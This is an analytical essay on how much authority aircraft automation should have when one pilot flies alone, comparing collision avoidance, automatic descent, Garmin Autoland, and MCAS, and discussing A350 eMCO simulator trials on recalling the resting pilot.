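Aircraft already carry several systems that act in an emergency without waiting for a pilot. An airliner's autopilot can avoid another aircraft, a business jet can descend by itself when the cabin loses pressure, a fighter can pull out of a dive, and some small aircraft can land themselves. Boeing also gave the 737 MAX a function that acted on its own, with disastrous results. Comparing these systems helps show how much of this authority a system should have when the first officer is asleep and the captain is flying alone.

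### Avoiding other aircraft and the ground

Airliners carry an airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS), which picks up transponder signals from nearby aircraft and calculates whether any will come too close. It first alerts the crew to the traffic, up to about 48 seconds before the closest approach. If the danger remains, it issues an instruction, such as to climb or descend, 15 to 35 seconds before that point. This instruction is called a resolution advisory, though it ranks as a warning. If both aircraft have ACAS, the systems coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. On most airliners, a pilot has about five seconds after the advisory to start the manoeuvre by hand.

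On the Airbus A380, the A350 and some other Airbus models, the autopilot flies the manoeuvre instead. The pilots' only notice is the earlier traffic alert, and the autopilot does not wait for their consent. It changes only the aircraft's vertical speed and returns it to the assigned altitude once the other aircraft has passed. A pilot who disagrees can disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand.

Leaving the choice to pilots has led to deaths. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, a controller told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend while their collision avoidance system was commanding a climb. They followed the controller and hit a cargo aircraft whose crew was following its own system's command to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Airbus function has been in service since about 2009, but public incident records seldom separate manoeuvres flown by the autopilot from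 those flown by hand, so its contribution is hard to measure.

Rutten and colleagues assume that every aircraft approved for eMCO will have this function. They point out that an unexpected manoeuvre may startle a lone pilot and interrupt a task, with no colleague to help resume it. The function also works only when the autopilot is on. In the A350 trials, one lone pilot disconnected the autopilot by accident while dealing with a hydraulic failure, and noticed only because doing so set off another alert.

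The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, in service on F-16 fighters since 2014, acts even later. It uses the aircraft's position and motion and a stored terrain map to predict continuously whether a pull-up would still clear the ground. As the margin shrinks, two chevrons on the pilot's display move toward each other. When they meet, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override it at any time.

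The designers of the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system delayed its pull-up until after a competent pilot would normally have started one, because fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interfering. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn and his F-16 dived towards the ground. The system pulled it up while his instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. An airliner in cruise has far more height to spare, so its system would need different timing, but it could still leave the pilot alone until the last safe moment.

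### Losing cabin pressure at 35,000 feet

A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves people less time to act than almost any other emergency in cruise. Rutten and colleagues cite FAA guidance that a person at 35,000 feet typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness after a rapid decompression. After that, the person may still be awake but can no longer act sensibly.

The captain has to put on an oxygen mask first, since US rules do not require a pilot who is alone at 35,000 feet to be wearing one already. Masks drop automatically in rest areas, but the first officer in the bunk has to wake up, understand what is happening and put one on within the same 15 seconds. The researchers say it is unclear whether somebody affected by sleep inertia can do this. Even if she succeeds, she must either stay in the bunk until the aircraft reaches a safe altitude or find a portable oxygen supply before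 walking to the cockpit.

The aircraft can't descend fast enough to save anyone who has no mask. At 6,000 feet per minute, descending from 35,000 to 10,000 feet takes a little over four minutes. The aircraft loses only 1,500 feet in the first 15 seconds, so a short countdown before the descent makes little difference to its height. But if the system waits for consent, after half a minute there may be nobody able to give it.

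If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet and the captain fumbles the mask, a system that needs the captain's "yes" before descending will stay at that altitude with both pilots unconscious. A system that descends unless somebody says "no" within 15 seconds will reach 10,000 feet about four and a half minutes after the pressure fails. A conscious captain can stop the descent under either design.

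A Learjet followed the first course in October 1999. The Air Current recounts that the aircraft lost pressure and its pilots did not respond to controllers for nearly four hours before it crashed in South Dakota. All six people on board died, including the golfer Payne Stewart. Investigators could not establish why the pilots did not get the oxygen they needed.

Several manufacturers now build the descent into the autopilot. On some Gulfstream business jets, if the autopilot is engaged when a low-pressure warning occurs above 40,000 feet, it turns the aircraft 90 degrees left, away from the route and its traffic, and descends to 15,000 feet. Airbus offers an automatic descent on the A350 in case the crew does not respond to the pressure warning. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre by disconnecting the autopilot. Rutten and colleagues assume that eMCO aircraft will start the descent automatically,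 while the captain checks that it is working and calls the first officer.

An unnecessary descent can cause problems, but they are small compared with the danger of leaving two unconscious pilots at 35,000 feet. The aircraft may pass through the altitudes of other flights, and over high mountains it cannot safely descend to 10,000 feet. Jet engines also burn much more fuel per mile at low altitude, so a false alarm in mid-ocean could force a diversion unless the captain climbs again soon.

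The automatic descent still doesn't replace the second pilot. If the first officer in the bunk never got her mask on, she may be unconscious, leaving the captain to finish the descent as the only working pilot. An airline planning eMCO would need to make sure separately that a pilot in the bunk gets oxygen, perhaps with an alarm loud enough to wake her at once and a mask she could put on half-asleep.

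### Garmin Autoland

The Learjet accident inspired Garmin, an American maker of cockpit electronics, to develop Autoland, an emergency system that could also land the aircraft. The FAA first certified it in 2020, for small aircraft that often fly with one pilot.

A pilot or passenger can start Emergency Autoland with a button. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, which covers the first three aircraft types to carry the system, also lists two automatic triggers. If the system senses erratic flying, it steadies the aircraft and checks whether the pilot responds. If the cabin loses pressure, the aircraft makes an emergency descent, and the system then checks for a response. In both cases, Autoland engages only when the pilot gives no input.

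Garmin Autoland then sets the emergency transponder code and broadcasts a mayday. It waits 25 seconds so controllers can move other traffic, then announces its destination and turns towards it. It chooses an airport by weather, wind, runway length and whether there is a control tower, and steers around terrain and significant weather on the way. After landing, it stops on the runway and shuts down the engines. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* notes that a pilot can switch the system off at any time.

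According to the FAA, the system does not check notices about closed or shortened runways, does not detect people or vehicles on the runway, and has no link to the collision avoidance system. It will not change its route on a controller's instructions. If it loses the satellite-navigation signal, the aircraft flies straight ahead and does not attempt a landing until the signal returns. The Air Current adds that the system cannot break off a landing and try again. Controllers therefore have to clear everyone else out of the aircraft's way.

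### The first emergency use

On 20 December 2025, Autoland landed a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop, at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. The aircraft had left Aspen with two pilots and no passengers. Its automated radio message announced "pilot incapacitation", and early reports repeated this.

The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, says the reports were wrong. In a statement quoted in Thurber's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, the company says the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. Both pilots immediately put on their masks. The emergency descent and Autoland systems engaged automatically, and the pilots chose to leave them on while they monitored the flight, ready to take over.

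The operator has an interest in defending its crew, but other evidence supports its account. Ryan Barstad, a corporate pilot flying nearby, told Thurber he heard a pilot report a loss of pressure on the emergency frequency, apparently through an oxygen mask. A fire-service video described by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) shows two people who had just left the aircraft on their own, and fire officials said nobody needed medical treatment. So at least one pilot could speak and reason during the emergency, and probably both could.

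The loss of pressure started the sequence, but the public accounts don't fully cover what happened before Autoland engaged. If the King Air's version works as the FAA describes for the earlier aircraft, the system should have checked for a response after the descent and engaged only when none came. The operator's statement doesn't mention this check. The pilots may have let the check time out on purpose, or missed it while dealing with their masks and the weather. The difference matters for design because the pilots would have chosen to use the system in the first case, while in the second the system would have responded to busy pilots as if they were unconscious.

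Official statements do not settle the question. Garmin confirmed the activation and the successful landing. The FAA said that the pilot had lost communication with controllers and that an onboard emergency system had activated (Sweeney and Ali, 2025, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*). FlightGlobal reported that the agency was investigating. AvBrief reported in its headline, *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*, that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) was investigating too, but in a statement reproduced in the forum thread *La prima volta dell'Autoland*, the board said only that it was collecting information to decide whether to investigate.

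The pilots had reasons to leave the system on. They were in cloud over mountains, with ice forming on the aircraft, and did not know why the pressure had failed. The operator also blamed the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the equipment. In a recording described by The Air Current, one pilot said they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and another voice on the radio explained that changing frequency would mean cancelling Autoland. The tower controller treated the aircraft as having no radio, cleared it to land on any runway and held other traffic. Garmin had designed the system for a cockpit with no conscious crew, so these pilots lost most of their ability to coordinate with the controller.

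The flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. Pilots in command may break any rule as far as an emergency requires, and the operator relied on this authority. In The Air Current's view, the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame if the landing had gone wrong, even though the manual leaves out, for instance, that the system cannot abandon a landing.

Garmin's case for certification also depended on the pilot being unable to fly. Phil Straub, who heads its aviation division, told The Air Current that a flight which has lost its pilots is already unlikely to end well. Regulators therefore accepted a less reliable system than the ones that land airliners in fog, which have two or three copies of the critical equipment. This reasoning doesn't apply to a healthy crew. Suppose an automatic system crashes on one landing in 1,000. If the pilot is unconscious,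 it saves the aircraft the other 999 times. If it takes over from a pilot who would have crashed once in 100,000 landings, it makes a crash 100 times more likely. Under eMCO the first officer may be asleep but able to land the aircraft half an hour later, so to justify landing before she was ready, the system would need to be far safer than one that only has to improve on a certain crash.

Daleo (2026) reports in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had the equipment, and the Colorado landing was still its only recorded activation in a real emergency. In *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, Walsh (2026) counts more than 15 models that carry it. A large fleet is weak evidence of reliability if the system is hardly ever used. At the usual 95% confidence level, a single success is compatible with a true success rate as low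 as 5%. The evidence that Autoland works comes mostly from Garmin's flight tests and failure analysis.

### Why MCAS was different

MCAS, the flight-control function involved in both 737 MAX crashes, was meant to improve the aircraft's handling in the unusual case where a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the nose rose too far relative to the oncoming air. It moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down, and Boeing let it do this without warning the pilot or getting the pilot's consent.

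The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in less than ten seconds. The pilot's trim switches interrupted it, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them, so a sensor stuck at a false high reading could trigger it repeatedly. Pulling back on the control column did not stop it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

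On the Lion Air flight in 2018, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before the crew lost control. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight in 2019, the pilots used the correct cutout switches, which disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand, so switching MCAS off was no longer enough. They restored electrical power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

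The redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it never moves the stabiliser so far that a pilot cannot counter it with the control column.

| System | What it senses | What it controls | Where the action ends | Notice to the pilot | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot collision avoidance | Transponder signals from other aircraft | Vertical speed, usually for less than a minute | The aircraft pass at different heights | Traffic alert, then spoken instruction | Disconnect the autopilot |
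| Automatic emergency descent | Cabin pressure | One descent, sometimes with a turn | Air people can breathe | Pressure warning | Disconnect the autopilot |
| F-16 ground avoidance | Position, motion and a terrain map | One roll and pull-up | Climbing away from the ground | Converging symbols | Pilot can override at any time |
| Garmin Autoland | Satellite position, flight data, weather and pilot inputs | The rest of the flight | Stopped on a runway | Voice and display | Possible, but ends all the help |
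| Original MCAS | One angle sensor | Repeated nose-down movements | No fixed end | None | Trim switches pause it; cutout switches stop it |

The first three systems each take one brief action and then stop, leaving the aircraft in a state that is safe almost regardless of what caused the problem. MCAS had no such end point. It also kept acting when the pilot repeatedly trimmed the nose up, which was evidence of an error because a pilot who does that is probably not about to stall the aircraft by mistake. If the pilot repeatedly opposes an automatic system, the system should stop and report the disagreement.

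A system with independent sensors can cross-check its own readings, but a second sensor helps only if it can fail separately from the first. Two satellite receivers, for example, would both give wrong positions if they received the same false signal.

Autoland breaks the pattern because it takes over the whole aircraft. Garmin could justify this only by assuming that nobody was left to fly, so limited authority is not an absolute requirement. How much authority is reasonable depends on what will happen if the system does nothing. If nobody else will act, and acting in time would prevent the harm, the system should act when

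p × H > (1 − p) × h

Here p is the probability that the danger is real, H is the harm if the system fails to act on a real danger, and h is the harm if it acts on a false one. Suppose an unanswered loss of pressure is 1,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary descent. The system should descend even if only about one signal in 1,000 is genuine. If acting on a false danger is instead ten times as harmful as failing to act on a real one, the system should act only if the signal is right more than 91% of the time. MCAS was nearer the second case, because it guarded against a handling problem that would never arise on most flights, yet acting on a false reading could destroy the aircraft.

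Few decisions on an ocean flight fit the first case. A diversion, for instance, has no single result that is safe for every failure.

### Actions that nobody can undo

An engine fire is a harder case because both delay and a mistake are dangerous. On an Airbus, the pilot closes the thrust lever, switches the engine off and pushes its fire button, which cuts off fuel and other supplies. About ten seconds later, the pilot discharges the first fire bottle into the engine compartment. If the warning continues for another 30 seconds, the pilot discharges the second. Pilots can restart some engines after shutting them down, but not one that has been on fire, and each bottle works only once.

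Two-pilot crews have shut down the wrong engine, and a lone captain would have no colleague to notice the mistake. In 1989, the pilots of a British Midland Boeing 737 shut down the healthy engine after the other one failed, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth, England, killing 47 people. In 2015, a TransAsia ATR 72 lost power in one engine, a pilot shut down the other, and the aircraft crashed in Taipei, killing 43.

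*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), EASA's report on the A350 trials, lists three possible remedies. The crew could delay an irreversible action until the resting pilot has recovered, an automated system could check or approve it first, or the aircraft could carry it out itself. The report gives automatic engine shutdown and fire-extinguishing as an example of the third, but does not compare the three in detail.

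Waiting for the second pilot would restore the human cross-check. In an engine fire, it would also leave the fire burning for at least 15 minutes, the recovery period used in the A350 trials, and perhaps for 35. In the A320 experiment, crews with a newly woken first officer pushed the fire button after about one minute. To be certified as fireproof, a part must withstand a flame of about 1,100°C for 15 minutes; a fire-resistant part must withstand it for five. Waiting could therefore use up all the time for which the aircraft's fire protection has been proven.

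Rutten and colleagues do not apply this remedy to fires in their own risk assessment, where they assume that the captain alerts the resting pilot at once and may give her firefighting tasks while she is still groggy. Waiting makes more sense for irreversible actions that are not urgent, such as shutting down an engine that is slowly losing oil as a precaution. In that case, the captain can reduce thrust and watch the gauges while the resting pilot wakes up.

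When the captain reached for a fire button, the system could automatically check that the button was for the engine with the fire warning. If the check worked well, it would take only a second or two. It would catch a wrong-engine shutdown like the one at Kegworth, provided the sensors identified the right engine. To catch a false fire warning, it would need evidence from something other than the detector that produced the warning, such as engine temperature or vibration.

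The report's wording covers both a check that advises the captain and one that must approve the captain's action. The second kind might block a necessary shutdown if the fire has damaged its sensors. It would be safer to show the captain the disagreement and let them confirm the action with a second press. Both kinds need a captain who is awake and has a hand free.

Automating the shutdown would be fastest and would work even if the captain had fallen asleep, but a faulty detector could shut down a healthy engine. On a twin-engined aircraft over the ocean, this would remove half the thrust, force a descent and leave the flight dependent on one engine for perhaps two or three hours. A fault that affected both detectors could shut down both engines, so the system should never be able to shut down the last working engine.

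Pilots also shut down engines after false fire warnings, because the checklist requires them to treat the warning as real. Automating the shutdown would therefore add fewer wrong shutdowns than there are false warnings. But the captain would lose the chance to notice that a warning made no sense, or to arrange a descent before losing the thrust, as pilots in the Cranfield trials wanted to do.

The same inequality applies here. If an unfought fire is ten times as harmful as losing a healthy engine, the system should act when more than about 9% of warnings are real. Three hours from the nearest airport, losing an engine is more serious. If the fire is then only twice as harmful, at least a third of warnings would have to be real. Both thresholds apply only if nobody else will act. If a fit captain can push the button within a minute, automation saves at most that minute, and the case for taking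 the decision away from the captain is much weaker.

The remedies can work in sequence. While the first officer is on her way, the captain could shut down the engine, with an automated check against choosing the wrong one. If the captain did not respond to the fire warning within a short, announced time, the aircraft could shut down the engine itself, but only if separate sensors each detected a fire. It could then discharge the first extinguisher bottle, since discharging it into an engine that is already off wastes the bottle but does no further harm. The manufacturer would have to set the time limit from tests with tired pilots flying alone, because an alert two-pilot crew would respond within almost any limit.

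## When to call the absent pilot back, and how control is shared again

The captain has to call the first officer before needing her help. She may take 35 minutes to recover from sleep, so the captain must judge whether the flight will need two pilots in half an hour, often based on a single message. Some events always justify a call, but whether others do depends on things the captain cannot yet know. Pilots also have several reasons to put off the decision.

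### Which events end the rest period

In their risk assessment for EASA, Rutten and colleagues examined more than 20 events that could occur while one pilot flies alone under eMCO. The table groups the main events by whether the pilot has a choice about ending the rest period.

| Event | Does it end the rest period? | What the lone pilot must do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Always | Identify the failed engine, follow the procedure and almost always descend |
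| Unplanned change in speed or attitude | Always | Correct it immediately |
| Unplanned change in heading or altitude | Always | Correct it, usually with more time to find the cause |
| Security threat that involves the pilots | Always | Manage with few set procedures |
| Fire or smoke outside the cabin | Pilot alerts the colleague at once | Find and isolate the source, perhaps wearing a mask and goggles |
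| Bad weather or closed airspace ahead | Pilot's judgement | Change the route |
| Illness in the cabin | Pilot's judgement | Get medical advice and consider landing |
| Other system fault | Pilot's judgement, depending on complexity and lost performance | Follow the procedure and work out the consequences |
| Demanding exchange with controllers, the airline or the cabin | Pilot's judgement | Handle the conversation while flying |

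Speed and altitude are in the first group because the autopilot should be on throughout the rest period. If either changes unexpectedly, the autopilot has probably disconnected, failed or received a wrong setting. A security threat may block the resting pilot's way to the cockpit, so the captain should call that pilot back early. An unruly passenger doesn't end the rest period as long as the cabin crew can cope.

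The researchers set no detailed criteria for most of the events left to judgement, so a tired pilot has to decide whether they are too tired to handle the situation. The crew can remove some of this uncertainty by agreeing on plans before the rest period begins. For example, if both pilots have agreed how to get around a line of storms, the captain can carry out the plan alone. An unexpected storm is a better reason to call the resting pilot back.

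The researchers needed firmer rules for their simulator trials, so they gave the pilots a checklist. Its grounds for ending the rest period included high workload and an amber caution with a single chime. A pilot or a computer can easily recognise a caution, but the fuel imbalance on Air Transat Flight 236 produced only an advisory, and a sick passenger produces no alert. So a rule based on cautions would have to work alongside the pilot's judgement. The researchers chose these criteria for the experiment and say that real operations would need further research.

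### The A350 trials

In September 2024, nine crews each flew two emergencies in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. Rutten and colleagues made the captain the resting pilot on every flight, partly so that a captain could not make all the decisions alone. The other pilot, usually a senior first officer, had to press a button to call the captain back.

The researchers wanted the captain to return about two minutes after the call, but the recorded times ranged from 1 minute 9 seconds to 3 minutes 39 seconds. For 15 minutes after the call, the captain could study the displays and listen to the other pilot, but could not operate anything or take part in decisions. This restriction simulated recovery from sleep, since the captains had not actually slept. They had waited in a briefing room or a coffee bar, knowing that the rest period would end early.

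Nine crews are too few to support statistical conclusions. *Second Stakeholder Engagement Workshop Minutes of the Meeting* (Ferraiuolo, 2024) records that the project expected the trials to produce only anecdotal evidence. At that meeting, Juan Carlos Lozano of IFALPA suggested testing a first officer with the minimum experience as the worst case. The pilots who flew alone in Munich had between 3,200 and 15,000 flight hours, so the trials give little evidence of how a new first officer would cope.

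The results also lack a baseline. Buch (2023), in *Detailed Research and Test Activity Plan*, had intended each crew to fly one of its two scenarios with both pilots at the controls throughout, but the published results include no such flights. They can show what went wrong with one pilot in the cockpit, but not how often two pilots would have made the same mistakes.

#### A passenger falls ill

The first scenario was a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, with Lisbon about 20 minutes' flying time away. Ten minutes into the rest period, the cabin crew reported a dizzy passenger. He was unconscious at 20 minutes, but at 30 minutes he was awake and stable, with a doctor beside him. Five minutes later the doctor suspected a heart attack and asked for a landing as soon as possible. Meanwhile the weather at Lisbon worsened until strong crosswinds closed the airport.

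Two pilots called the captain after the first message and two after the second. Nobody called after the third, when the passenger seemed better. The other five waited until the doctor asked them to land. A pilot who called after the second message would have had a colleague free to work at about 35 minutes, just as the doctor made that request. The five who waited could not properly share the work until 50 to 53 minutes.

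The researchers concluded that the early callers tended to have less work, but the individual ratings support this only weakly. Pilots used a scale from 0 to 10 to rate the mental demand of the period before the captain resumed work. The early and late callers both averaged 3.9. One early caller rated it 8.5 after his crew chose an airport very close by, which forced them into a steep descent. Without his rating, the early callers averaged 2.3. The early callers also spent less of the emergency alone, so the two groups were not rating the same amount of work.

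The crew that hurried down had asked for information about medical care near the airport but never checked for a reply. They had called the captain early, but lost the extra time by choosing an airport so close.

Three of the late callers chose an airport before the captain returned. Two picked Seville, and their captains later agreed. The third turned towards Lisbon, having overlooked the notice that it had closed. He noticed the mistake while explaining his decision to the captain, and they went to Faro instead. They lost only a few minutes, but the consequences could have been much worse if they had discovered the closure during the approach.

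The captain's return did not always prevent this kind of mistake. In another crew, a captain who came back early had missed an airport notice that arrived while he was away, and he also proposed Lisbon at first. The crew eventually chose Rabat.

#### Two hydraulic systems fail

In the second scenario, the aircraft was flying from Munich to San Francisco and was over the ocean between Scotland and Iceland when one hydraulic system overheated. This triggered the amber caution that the briefing had listed as a reason to call the captain back. When he got back to his seat, the researchers made the other hydraulic system lose fluid, leaving the aircraft dependent on an electrical backup.

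All nine pilots called the captain after the first fault. Five called within about half a minute of the fault's scheduled time, and the slowest took about three and a half minutes. One pilot said he had done the first checklist actions before calling because they mattered more than waking the captain a few seconds sooner. A clear rule made the timing of calls much more consistent than it was when the passenger fell ill, although the pilots knew the researchers expected them to follow the rule.

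| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | Passenger illness | Hydraulic failures |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot flying, until the captain resumed work | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Pilot flying, with the captain working | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| Captain, after resuming work | 2.2 | 6.8 |

Individual ratings varied widely around the medians. Two pilots gave the first part of the hydraulic emergency a 10, and two others gave it a 0. Several said that the A350's displays and automation made the failures manageable and that they would have been much harder to handle in an older Airbus. The autopilot also kept working. The pilot who accidentally disconnected it seconds after the first fault promptly switched it back on and blamed the mistake on his workload.

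Deciding where to land was harder than dealing with the hydraulics. Pilots had to enter the failure into the landing calculation by hand, and all of them did, but three crews left out the thrust reversers, which help slow the aircraft and still worked. The calculation then gave a landing distance of more than 3,400 metres, too long for every airport except London, about an hour farther away. According to the study's text, all three crews headed there, but its table of results lists London for only two.

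The researchers could not tell whether these crews had forgotten the reversers or had deliberately left them out as a safety margin. Leaving them out would be defensible on a normal flight, but another hour in the air for extra runway is hard to justify when two hydraulic systems have failed and a red message says to land as soon as possible.

#### Captains who could not sit still

The captains broke the 15-minute ban in 11 of the 18 flights. Some helped decide where to land, while others calculated landing performance or changed settings. In two of the illness flights, the captain was working as pilot monitoring within three minutes of the call.

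Pilots told the researchers that adrenaline would wake them quickly and that the 15-minute ban was too long. The trials can't show whether adrenaline would do this, because everyone was already awake. But if captains would not obey the ban in a simulator, where breaking it gained them little, they are unlikely to obey it when the aircraft is in danger. The pilots at the controls did see one advantage in the ban, which was that the returning captain did not distract them while they finished the checklist.

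### Why pilots put off the call

The illness scenario was difficult because reports of the passenger's condition kept changing. A pilot who heard that the passenger was unconscious might reasonably have waited for the next report, which said he was better. By the time it was obvious whether to wake the captain, it was too late for the captain to help with the first decisions. Deciding whether to ask for help also added to the pilot's workload. One participant said that weighing the sick passenger against waking the captain "took quite a lot of mental capacity".

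Rank made the call more awkward because first officers worried about waking a captain unnecessarily. Almost all the pilots mentioned this kind of peer pressure. The pilots also expected experienced colleagues to call later than inexperienced ones, and captains to wait longest. Experience may help pilots recognise a minor illness, but it may also lead them to wait when a less confident colleague would ask for help.

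A first officer who does not call the captain may have to make a decision that feels like someone else's. One told the researchers, "The diversion decision is not a SFO [senior first officer] decision". Yet the ban meant he had to wait 15 minutes before the captain could take part. Another pilot did wait, and flew on towards Iceland, away from the British airports, with both hydraulic systems failed.

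Calling a pilot back early means rescheduling the later rest periods, and it could have larger consequences for the airline. If eMCO also extended the limits on flight time, which ECA believes is its aim, a flight might be legal only if both pilots completed their planned rest. Interrupting that rest could then force the aircraft to land before reaching its destination. Pilots in the trials feared this outcome, although Rutten and colleagues assumed that the limits would not change.

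A simulator can't reproduce most of these pressures. Some participants said they would probably have waited longer on a real flight, so the recall times from Munich may be shorter than real ones.

### How likely the need has to be

Calling the first officer back too late may leave the captain alone for the worst part of an emergency, which is worse than wasting some of the first officer's sleep by calling too early. The captain should therefore not wait until a problem is more likely than not to need both pilots.

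Let p be the probability that the flight will need the first officer, C the cost of a needless call and B the benefit of a timely one. As with an automatic action, the call is worthwhile when its expected benefit, p × B, is greater than its expected cost, (1 − p) × C. That happens when

p > C / (B + C)

If a needless call does 1 unit of harm and a timely call does 20 units of good, the captain should call when the chance that the situation will need two pilots is at least 1/21, or about 5%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. If they are roughly right, an unconscious passenger probably justifies a call, but a dizzy one may not.

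Under the same formula, if fear of annoying a captain makes the penalty for calling feel five times as large, the first officer's threshold rises from about 5% to 20% (5/25). If a call would force the flight to land early and therefore carry a penalty of 10 units, the threshold rises to 33% (10/30). The danger to the passengers is the same in each case, but the pilot waits for much stronger evidence. An airline that planned its flights around uninterrupted rest would, in effect, discourage pilots from waking their colleagues.

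B depends on when the captain calls. In the illness scenario, waiting from the first message to the second did little harm, because a captain called at 20 minutes would have been free to work by 35. Waiting for the third message used up that margin. The captain should therefore ask whether the first officer could still be ready in time if the next report is bad. If she could not, waiting for that report commits the captain to managing without her.

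#### When most calls turn out to be needless

A low threshold will produce many false calls. If the probability were exactly 5% every time, 19 calls in 20 would be needless. The actual proportion should be lower, because in many genuine emergencies the probability would be far above the threshold, but a crew that followed the rule would still wake people for nothing fairly often.

The harm from each call (C) also changes during a flight. Losing half an hour of sleep once may matter little, but a third interruption could leave the first officer too tired to land safely. If C rises from 1 to 3 while B stays at 20, the threshold rises to 13%. This added fatigue is a sound reason for the captain to become more reluctant to call, but embarrassment about the first two calls and a desire to keep the flight on schedule are not.

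False calls can also reduce the benefit of later ones if the first officer starts to respond more slowly. With C at 3 and B down to 10, the threshold becomes 23%. The arrangement is then close to failing, because the captain needs strong evidence before calling the only available colleague. At some point the crew would do better to stop taking turns sleeping and finish the cruise together.

Airlines could track both needless calls and late ones. Needless calls are easy to count because each one wakes a pilot, but late calls are harder to find because a captain who coped alone may never mention it. An airline that counted only needless calls would gradually teach its pilots to call late more often.

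### Who should make the call

The pilot at the controls should always be free to call the resting pilot back, without having to justify it to them. The resting pilot cannot judge the need, and asking for permission would mean waking them anyway. But the captains in the A320 experiment were reluctant to call even when their instructions required it, so leaving the decision entirely to the lone pilot would repeat that problem.

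The aircraft could call the absent pilot back automatically for events with clear criteria. If an engine fails or the autopilot disconnects unexpectedly, the system could wake the first officer while the captain deals with the fault. The main benefit would be that nobody has to take responsibility for disturbing a colleague. It would save the captain little effort, since pressing a call button takes a second. The captain would still need a way to cancel the call within a few seconds, for instance after disconnecting the autopilot by accident.

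A system would need to be slower to call the first officer back for a sick passenger or a distant storm. It could show the captain how long the first officer needs to recover and when the nearest airport will pass out of reach, then suggest a call if the margin between the two is getting small. The captain could decline because of information the system lacks. If the captain doesn't answer, the system should wake the first officer, because the lack of response may be a more serious problem than the storm.

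During the departure briefing, the pilots can agree on some of the events that warrant calling the absent pilot back. Pilots in the trials by Rutten and colleagues wanted the criteria to be as clear as possible. A captain about to rest could say, "Wake me if a passenger loses consciousness." The first officer would then be following an instruction instead of imposing on a superior. This needs no new equipment, but it works only for events that the pilots think to mention.

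### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the final report of the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, the captain left for his rest at about 2:02 a.m. Universal Time, with two co-pilots at the controls. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, after ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

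The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and then stalled, meaning the wings lost much of their lift. The other co-pilot called the captain several times, and the captain came back at 2:11:42, 97 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected. The aircraft was still at about 35,000 feet but falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute. The recording ends at 2:14:28, 2 minutes and 46 seconds after his return.

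Before the captain came in, a stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds. This warning, the clearest sign of the problem, stopped within seconds of his arrival because the measured airspeeds had become so low that the computers rejected them as invalid. The co-pilots had heard it but did not tell him that the aircraft had stalled, because they had not realised this themselves. None of the three recognised the stall in time to recover.

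The captain had been away for less than ten minutes, and he returned faster than a pilot asleep in a bunk could be expected to. A quicker recall would have helped only if it had brought him back before the aircraft stalled. He lacked an account of the previous minute and a half, and the people who could have given it were confused and overloaded.

Air France 447 shows how little a crew gains from another experienced pilot who doesn't know what has happened or what the others have tried. It is not evidence about flying alone, because two pilots were at the controls throughout. An aircraft system could have recorded both the events and the crew's actions without the crew's confusion, but it would have had to summarize them in a few words because nobody had time to read a history of the flight.

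### Bringing the returning pilot up to date

The captains in the A350 trials thought they had caught up quickly. Rutten and colleagues asked both pilots to rate their awareness of the situation out of 70. During the hydraulic emergency, the captains' median score before they resumed work was 46.9, compared with 32.8 for the pilots who had been there from the start. The captains' median fell to 38.6 after they began working.

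The researchers took the first result as a sign that the captains had regained awareness quickly, helped by displays that listed the faults and their consequences. Another explanation is that the captains did not yet know what they had missed. Buch had warned in the test plan that people with poor awareness may not realise it, and therefore preferred to study awareness by reviewing video recordings with the crew. The fall in the captains' scores fits this explanation, though it could also reflect the growing difficulty of the task.

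Some captains noticed that they could see the state of the aircraft but not how it had reached that state or what the other pilot had already done. One suggested adding a box to the resting pilot's display that would summarise the situation.

#### What the system should have recorded

Rutten and colleagues want aircraft systems to summarise how important readings have developed during the rest period. For the first officer returning to the ocean flight, a useful record would include:

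- every alert, with the time it began and ended, including alerts that have stopped;
- changes to the autopilot, route and altitude, and whether the captain or the system made them;
- fuel on board compared with the fuel the engines have used;
- messages from controllers and the cabin, and new weather reports and airport notices;
- checklist steps that the captain has completed, skipped or left unfinished;
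- airports that the captain considered, and when each will pass out of reach.

The order matters more than the length. The first line should give the current danger, followed by what changed and what the captain has done about it. Everything else can wait until she has time to look for it. A record of airport notices might have revealed both mistakes about Lisbon if it had marked the notices that arrived during the rest period.

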